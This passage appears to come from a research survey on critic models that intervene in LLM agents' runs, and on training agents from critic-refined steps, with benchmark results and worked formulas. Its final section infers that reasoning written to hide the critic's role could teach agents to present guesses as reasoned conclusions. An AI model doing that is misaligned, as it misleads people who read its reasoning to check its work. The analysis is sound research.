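This is weaker evidence for predicting the effect of an intervention than the results on regret. A simpler controller that only looked for faulty observations, and intervened about as often, gained 2.00 points with 6 recoveries and no disruptions. The one-point difference between the two controllers could easily be chance. The researchers also created the faults and timed CIR's checks from when each fault occurred, whereas a critic working with an ordinary agent doesn't know when a mistake will occur.

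### Waiting for the agent to recover

Agents correct about half of their own errors on OSWorld, so a critic could save effort by intervening only when an error is likely to last. Duan and colleagues developed ReCoF to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it. Its input is the task and up to five recent steps, including any screenshots. Several classifiers trained on earlier errors each make a prediction, and a language model makes a separate one. A final model then combines the classifiers' predictions, with weights that depend on the language model's prediction and on which agent made the error.

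On 238 test errors, ReCoF's macro-F1 was between 73.0% and 74.2% for the three agents, while the best alternative for each agent scored between 61.7% and 72.9%. Macro-F1 combines the share of cases a method finds with the share of its predictions that are right, averaged over lasting and self-corrected errors. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReCoF identified 74.7% of the lasting errors, and 69.6% of its warnings were correct. If a critic acted on those warnings, about 30% of its interventions would be on errors that the agent was going to fix itself.

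Duan and colleagues did not intervene in any runs, so it is unknown whether ReCoF would raise the success rate. Their test also started from errors that annotators had already found, while a live critic would have to find them first. The critic may also be unable to fix an error that the agent can't fix, as in the lost runs in the ALFWorld experiment where quitting was the best choice.

Waiting is also risky. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks. Half had made their decisive error by step 7, and the runs became unrecoverable around step 12, but the first visible failure appeared only around step 16. Monitors detected no more than 8.7% of the failures before it was too late. The finding that judged errors come late covers only runs that a message could still save, and it measures position relative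 to the length of the run, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this analysis.

HiSentinel, a critic built by Zhao and colleagues with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, reads each action that a coding agent proposes before it takes effect. It can allow the action, send it back with a correction, or pause the run to ask a person for missing information. For its training data, GPT-5.5 labelled recorded actions using what happened afterwards, and human reviewers rejected 25.3% of the proposed interventions. The small critic, which can't see outcomes, then learned from the judgements of a larger model that could.

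HiSentinel raised task completion by up to 14% on 50 bug reports and by up to 10% on 100 tasks with important details missing. These are the best results in two small tests, so the typical gain is probably lower. The labels record whether an intervention looked worthwhile in hindsight, but nobody checked this by continuing the runs with and without it. That check matters because Shen and colleagues found that steps that look like mistakes often don't lower an agent's chance of success.

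### Stepping in more than once

Most of these methods learn from single interventions, after which the agent continues alone. If the critic intervenes repeatedly, the agent no longer behaves as it did in the training data, and the predicted gains may not apply.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with SURE-Act, a controller for agents that use tools on a user's behalf. At each turn, the controller picks the type of action: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The agent then writes the action. To train the controller, the researchers tried every permitted type at 1,036 points and let the agent finish alone each time, which gave 3,115 outcomes.

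They returned control to the agent for the rest of the run once the controller had proposed the same type of action three times in a row. Of the five rules they tested for limiting intervention, only this one still had a positive effect after they adjusted for the mix of tasks. The largest gain was 0.0575 in the benchmark's overall score, with Qwen3-4B.

A single well-timed intervention may achieve most of the possible gain. When VoS and the methods compared with it could send Gemma up to five messages per run on AppWorld, every method that helped got at least 70% of its best gain from one message.

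### A worked decision

CIR's formula can be applied to the vague first query in the museum example, where the agent had an 82% chance of success if it continued and 84% if it redid the query. Then

rescue = (1 − 0.82) × 0.84 ≈ 0.151

harm = 0.82 × (1 − 0.84) ≈ 0.131

If saving a run and spoiling one count equally, the value of intervening is 0.151 − 0.131 = 0.02, so the critic should step in if this gain outweighs the extra computation. If spoiling a run counts twice as much as saving one, the value is 0.151 − 2 × 0.131 ≈ −0.11, so the critic should not step in.

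The second answer multiplies the probabilities as if the two outcomes were independent, but a run that would succeed without help will often succeed with it too. Given only the 82% and 84%, the true chance of spoiling the run could be anything from 0 to 0.16. With a weight of 2, the value of intervening is then between +0.02 and −0.14. Narrowing this range would require continuing many runs from the same step, with and without the intervention, so Xiao and colleagues don't treat the two scores as probabilities.

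The decision is easier for the next query, about Reed's birthplace. If the agent has a 30% chance of success when it continues and a 78% chance when it redoes the query, the rescue score is 0.546 and the harm score is 0.066. Under the same assumption, the critic should step in unless spoiling a run is more than eight times as bad as saving one is good.

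## Can an agent learn from refined steps and then work without the critic?

Using a critic in every run adds computation to each task and sometimes causes a run to fail that would have succeeded. Training the agent on refined steps confines both problems to the training stage. The critic revises the agent's actions during practice runs, the agent learns from the better actions, and it then works on users' tasks without the critic.

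### ProCeedRL's training objective

Gao and colleagues designed ProCeedRL for this purpose. The agent makes a group of eight runs at each task, four with the critic and four without. A run earns a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the training compares it with the rest of its group:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes the actions in a run more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If all eight runs fail, their rewards are equal, so the agent learns nothing from the task. Critic-guided runs can supply successes. If all four ordinary runs fail and two of the four guided runs succeed, A is about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure.

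Refined steps need special treatment because they were written in response to a critique that the agent won't have later. In failed runs, the software masks these steps, leaving them out of the update. Gao and colleagues warn that making such unfamiliar text even less likely could destabilise training. In successful runs, the software weights each refined token by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's own probability of producing that token. Tokens from the agent's ordinary steps have a weight of 1.

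Without this weight, a successful run raises the model's internal score for a token in proportion to 1 − p. The last column of the table shows 1 − p multiplied by the weight.

| Probability p | Weight p(1 − p) | Update without weight | Update with weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

At a probability of 0.99, the agent would almost certainly have written the token anyway, so it has little to learn. At 0.01, the unweighted update would be at its largest, and many such updates could change the agent's usual behaviour a lot. The weight makes these updates about a hundred times smaller. The agent learns most from refinements it would sometimes, but not reliably, choose on its own. But it learns very slowly from corrections it would almost never have produced, which may be the most useful kind.

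### ProCeedRL's results

On the five sets of search questions, Qwen3-8B scored 3.8 percentage points higher on average when trained with ProCeedRL than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it scored higher on every set. Gao and colleagues adjusted the group sizes so that both methods used a similar amount of computation. But an agent trained with about twice as many rewinds did worse on average than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

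The critic on these tasks was DeepSeek-V3-0528, a stronger model, so the agent might simply have learned to imitate it. To check this, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the agent on DeepSeek's own successful runs. ProCeedRL scored higher than this copy on four of the five sets, and its average across all five was 4.9 points higher. On GAIA, fine-tuning scored 15.0% and ProCeedRL 13.8%, a difference of two questions out of 165. Imitating complete runs therefore doesn't explain the whole gain. But ordinary reinforcement learning didn't use DeepSeek after the initial fine-tuning, so some of ProCeedRL's lead over it may still come from the stronger model.

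In ALFWorld, the household simulation, the agent served as its own critic. These are the success rates in familiar and unfamiliar rooms:

| Training | 8B, familiar | 8B, unfamiliar | 1.7B, familiar | 1.7B, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 47.1% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| Fine-tuning on successful runs | 47.4% | 50.3% | – | – |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.2% | 53.2% | 18.7% | 24.1% |
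| ProCeedRL | 51.4% | 55.2% | 20.4% | 23.3% |
| ProCeedRL variant with fine-tuning | 57.1% | 59.0% | – | – |

Without a stronger model's help, ProCeedRL has only a small advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. In unfamiliar rooms, the 8B model completed about three more of the 134 tasks with ProCeedRL, while the 1.7B model completed about one fewer. The variant in the last row, which fine-tuned the agent on successful runs collected with the critic, did best, so the guided runs may matter more than the weighting scheme.

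### How much of the critic's benefit remains

The trained agent doesn't keep all of the benefit of a live critic. In unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, the untrained 8B agent succeeded 69.2% of the time when it acted as its own critic, while the trained agent working alone succeeded 55.2% of the time.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make similar comparisons for three small agents in *Beyond Corrected Actions*. Their expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed the agents' practice runs, and the agents trained on its critiques and corrections. In a separate test, the expert watched live and replaced any action it judged wrong. The tasks came from WebShop, the simulated store, and from the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves customers under a written company policy. The last column gives the gain from training as a share of the gain from live intervention.

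| Agent and test | Untrained, alone | Untrained, live critic | Trained, alone | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld (ProCeedRL) | 47.1% | 69.2% | 55.2% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, τ²-Bench | 24.5% | 66.7% | 46.6% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, τ²-Bench | 42.4% | 71.4% | 52.1% | 33% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, τ²-Bench | 47.8% | 77.9% | 60.3% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, WebShop | 43.1% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 60% |
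| Gemma 4 E4B, WebShop | 42.1% | 80.0% | 62.6% | 54% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, WebShop | 24.3% | 81.0% | 58.9% | 61% |

Agents trained on the refined steps kept between a third and three fifths of the critic's gain when they worked without it. Training can't transfer all of the gain if the critic's help consists of facts about the current run, such as which drawer is empty. The expert had access to the correct product when it wrote the WebShop training data. If it also had access during live runs, we shouldn't expect an agent working alone to do as well.

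On the search benchmark Frames, by contrast, the agent trained with ProCeedRL scored 46.4% without a critic, while the untrained agent scored 41.2% with DeepSeek as its live critic. But an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 43.6%, so refined steps account for only part of that difference.

A trained agent may still benefit from a critic. On τ²-Bench, the three agents did better with both training and live correction than with either alone, and the expert had fewer actions to correct. On WebShop, the expert also made fewer corrections, but with its help the trained agents succeeded on only 68% to 75% of tasks, compared with 80% or 81% for the untrained agents. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the expert doesn't catch the mistakes that remain after training. The WebShop test has only 100 tasks, although success rates dropped for all three agents.

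### Learning to turn back from a mistake

ProCeedRL replaces a poor step, so the training text shows how to avoid the mistake but not how to recover from it. Two methods from 2025 leave the mistake in the training text and add a return to a good path after it.

*STeCa* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with Llama-2-7B, an old model by current standards, fine-tuned on expert runs in household simulations. The agent tried alternatives to the expert's actions, then continued the task to the end five times after each one to estimate the chance of success. If the chance was lower than after the expert's previous action, the new action counted as a deviation. Five continuations give a noisy estimate, so some harmless actions must have counted as deviations. GPT-4o then received the history, the bad action and the correct one, and wrote a thought that acknowledged the mistake and led to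 the correct action. The rest of the expert's run came after that action.

After training on these runs and on successful ones, the agent averaged 70.9% across four test sets. Fine-tuning on expert runs alone gave 62.5%. IPR, the earlier method that scores a step by repeatedly continuing the run from it, gave 68.6%.

When the agent wrote the reflections instead of GPT-4o, its scores fell on all four test sets and its average dropped to 68.0%, slightly below IPR's. Both models had to justify the same correct actions, so the difference came from the quality of their explanations. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only on expert runs can't reflect well. Qwen3-8B's success as its own critic suggests that a newer model might do better.

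*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did not use a stronger model. It used a tree search to collect pairs of runs that started identically and then diverged, one ending well and the other badly. The agent read the bad run and picked out the first mistake it could recognise. The software cut the run there, inserted one of ten prewritten reflections, and continued with the good run. However, the good run's actions start from the point where the two runs diverged, so the combined run may contain actions that would be impossible after the mistake.

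After three rounds of this training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.7 out of 100 on WebShop, ScienceWorld and a crafting game. It averaged 62.4 when the training examples corrected course only at the end of each bad run. Yuan and colleagues also tested recovery by cutting failed runs at random points and having different agents continue them. The Agent-R agent scored 46.8, compared with 35.7 for the agent trained on late corrections and 10.8 for one trained only on perfect runs. Training only on perfect runs apparently teaches an agent little about correcting mistakes.

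Agent-R doesn't always outperform plain imitation of expert actions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, reran Agent-R with newer models and compared the two methods. With Qwen3-8B, Agent-R was slightly better on ALFWorld but worse on WebShop (24.1% against 28.0%) and ScienceWorld (17.0 against 21.9). With Olmo-3-7B, it was better on all three.

Later training can also weaken a habit of self-correction. In *MetaAct-RL*, Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on mathematical solutions that included critiques and refinements. These made up 34.6% of the model's reasoning steps, but the share fell to 26.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The decline isn't necessarily harmful, since a model that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, but Xi and colleagues regard it as a failure. They raised the share to 46.0% by rewarding longer correct solutions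 and starting half of the practice attempts just after an incorrect step.

### Training on critiques

A corrected action shows the agent what to do, but not why its own action was wrong. Zeng and colleagues tested whether explaining the mistake also helps. For each step that the expert judged wrong, their method keeps the mistake in the context and adds a message saying that a coach has flagged it. The agent then learns to write the expert's critique followed by the corrected action. This happens only in training, and the agent later works without a coach or the need to criticise itself.

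They compared four versions that used the same practice runs and expert judgements. The averages below cover four agents on each of two tests.

| Training text for a wrong step | Mistake stays in context | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 42.8% |
| Corrected action | No | 51.2% |
| Corrected action | Yes | 52.5% |
| Critique | Yes | 57.4% |
| Critique and corrected action | Yes | 59.5% |

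Training on critiques alone beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight cases. But a critique often implies the right action, as when the critique is that the agent clicked "Buy Now" before choosing a colour, so the agent may still need to know the right action. The full method's average lead over corrected actions is 8.4 points, but it falls to 5.6 without Nemotron on WebShop, which scored 31.6% with corrected actions and 58.9% with the full method.

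The critiques depended on information that the agent lacked. On τ²-Bench, the expert normally saw the correct sequence of actions and the grading criteria. Hiding these from the expert lowered the trained agents' success by 7.5 points on average. It was less important for the expert to be a stronger model than the agent. Gemma 4 31B improved by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop when it learned from critiques it wrote of its own runs, though it had the extra information when it wrote them.

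### Training the agent to judge actions

Agentic Critical Training gives the agent some of a critic's skill before it learns to act. For each step of an expert's run, Liu and colleagues had the untrained model propose an alternative action. The model then saw both actions in random order, reasoned about them, and received a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's. Next it was trained to imitate the expert, and then with ordinary reinforcement learning. The finished agent writes its actions without comparing candidates.

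The method assumes that the expert's action is better, although two different actions can be equally good. Still, adding this first stage improved the average result with both models:

| Model and training | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 39.5% | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, with judging first | 91.5% | 42.8% | 34.6 |
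| Olmo-3-7B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 77.1% | 23.4% | 12.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B, with judging first | 83.8% | 24.1% | 21.7 |

Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because Qwen3-8B did worse on every test when it spent the same number of training rounds on more reinforcement learning instead. The method of learning to judge made less difference. Using the same pairs of actions, direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains the model to favour one of two answers, came within 1.1 to 2.6 points.

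### When a fixed critic goes stale

As an agent learns, it makes different mistakes, and a critic that suited it at the start may become less useful. Li and colleagues address this in *No More Stale Feedback* with ECHO, which trains the critic alongside the agent. ECHO's critic judges whole runs, not single steps, and the agent makes a new attempt after each critique. The agent's reward is the new score. If the score rises from s₀ to s₁, the critic's reward is

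ln((1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁))

The critic gets a larger reward for the same improvement when a run is already good. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a reward of 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.29.

| Model and training | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
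| Qwen3-4B, critic trained alongside | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, critic trained alongside | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 |

The critic trained alongside the agent did best in every test, and training took only 11% to 25% longer than ordinary reinforcement learning. With a fixed critic, both models did worse on ScienceWorld than with no critic. However, the fixed critic received no training, so its poor results could reflect a lack of skill as much as a failure to keep up with the agent as it changed. Freezing a critic halfway through its training would help to separate these two explanations.

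Other evidence from the same experiment does suggest that the fixed critic became stale. The agent's typical errors changed during training. On WebShop, the agent with the fixed critic did well at first but then improved more slowly and fell behind. The critic that kept learning also changed its advice. At first, 62% of its WebShop critiques gave general guidance and 13% identified precise errors, but by the end the shares were 9% and 42%.

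As an agent takes fewer poor actions, false alarms make up a larger share of the critic's interventions, so the critic can become less useful even if the kinds of mistake stay the same. ProCeedRL may have this problem on search tasks, where the agent improves but the critic, DeepSeek, stays fixed. Gao and colleagues don't measure how the value of the critic's interventions changes during training.

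A fixed critic can still help if it keeps judging new runs. Zeng and colleagues had the same expert review the trained agents' new runs and then trained the agents again. Success on WebShop rose by another 5.3 points on average, and all four agents improved. On τ²-Bench, two agents improved and two got worse.

### Reasoning that leaves out the critic

ProCeedRL also trains the agent on reasoning that omits the real reason for each correction, because the refining prompts forbid any mention of the critic. This restriction has a practical purpose, since the trained agent will have no critic to refer to.

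Sometimes this is harmless. In the museum example, the refined step might begin with the thought that the agent should confirm who founded the museum before looking up a birthplace, which the agent could have concluded from what it had read. In ALFWorld, however, the discarded observation may show the critic that a drawer is empty. The refined thought might then state that the mug is probably on the shelf, even though nothing in the agent's context supports this. Learning from such text could lead the agent to present guesses as reasoned conclusions, which could mislead people who read its reasoning to check its work. This is an inference from the prompts, because Gao and colleagues didn't test how the instruction affects the agent's reasoning.

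The p(1 − p) weight may limit the problem. If the agent has no basis for predicting a detail, it gives that detail's token a low probability, so the token has little effect on training. A detail such as "shelf" could still have a substantial effect, because it is a plausible guess.

Zeng and colleagues use a more direct safeguard in their WebShop prompt, telling the expert not to mention the target product and to justify each correction from what the agent can see on the screen. That should prevent unsupported claims, although the expert still uses its hidden knowledge to decide which actions to flag. They also have the expert write in the first person, as if the agent were reflecting on its own step, but didn't test the effect of this either.

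An agent's actions can improve even when its training text doesn't explain the correction. Agent-R picked its prewritten reflections at random, so they could not describe the specific error, yet the agent became much better at recovering from mistakes. In a test by Liu and colleagues, written reasoning had a limited influence on a model trained to judge actions. The model chose the expert's action in 86.5% of 400 ALFWorld pairs when it reasoned first and in 80.8% when it had to answer immediately. When the researchers gave it a false argument for the other action, its accuracy fell to 50.8%.
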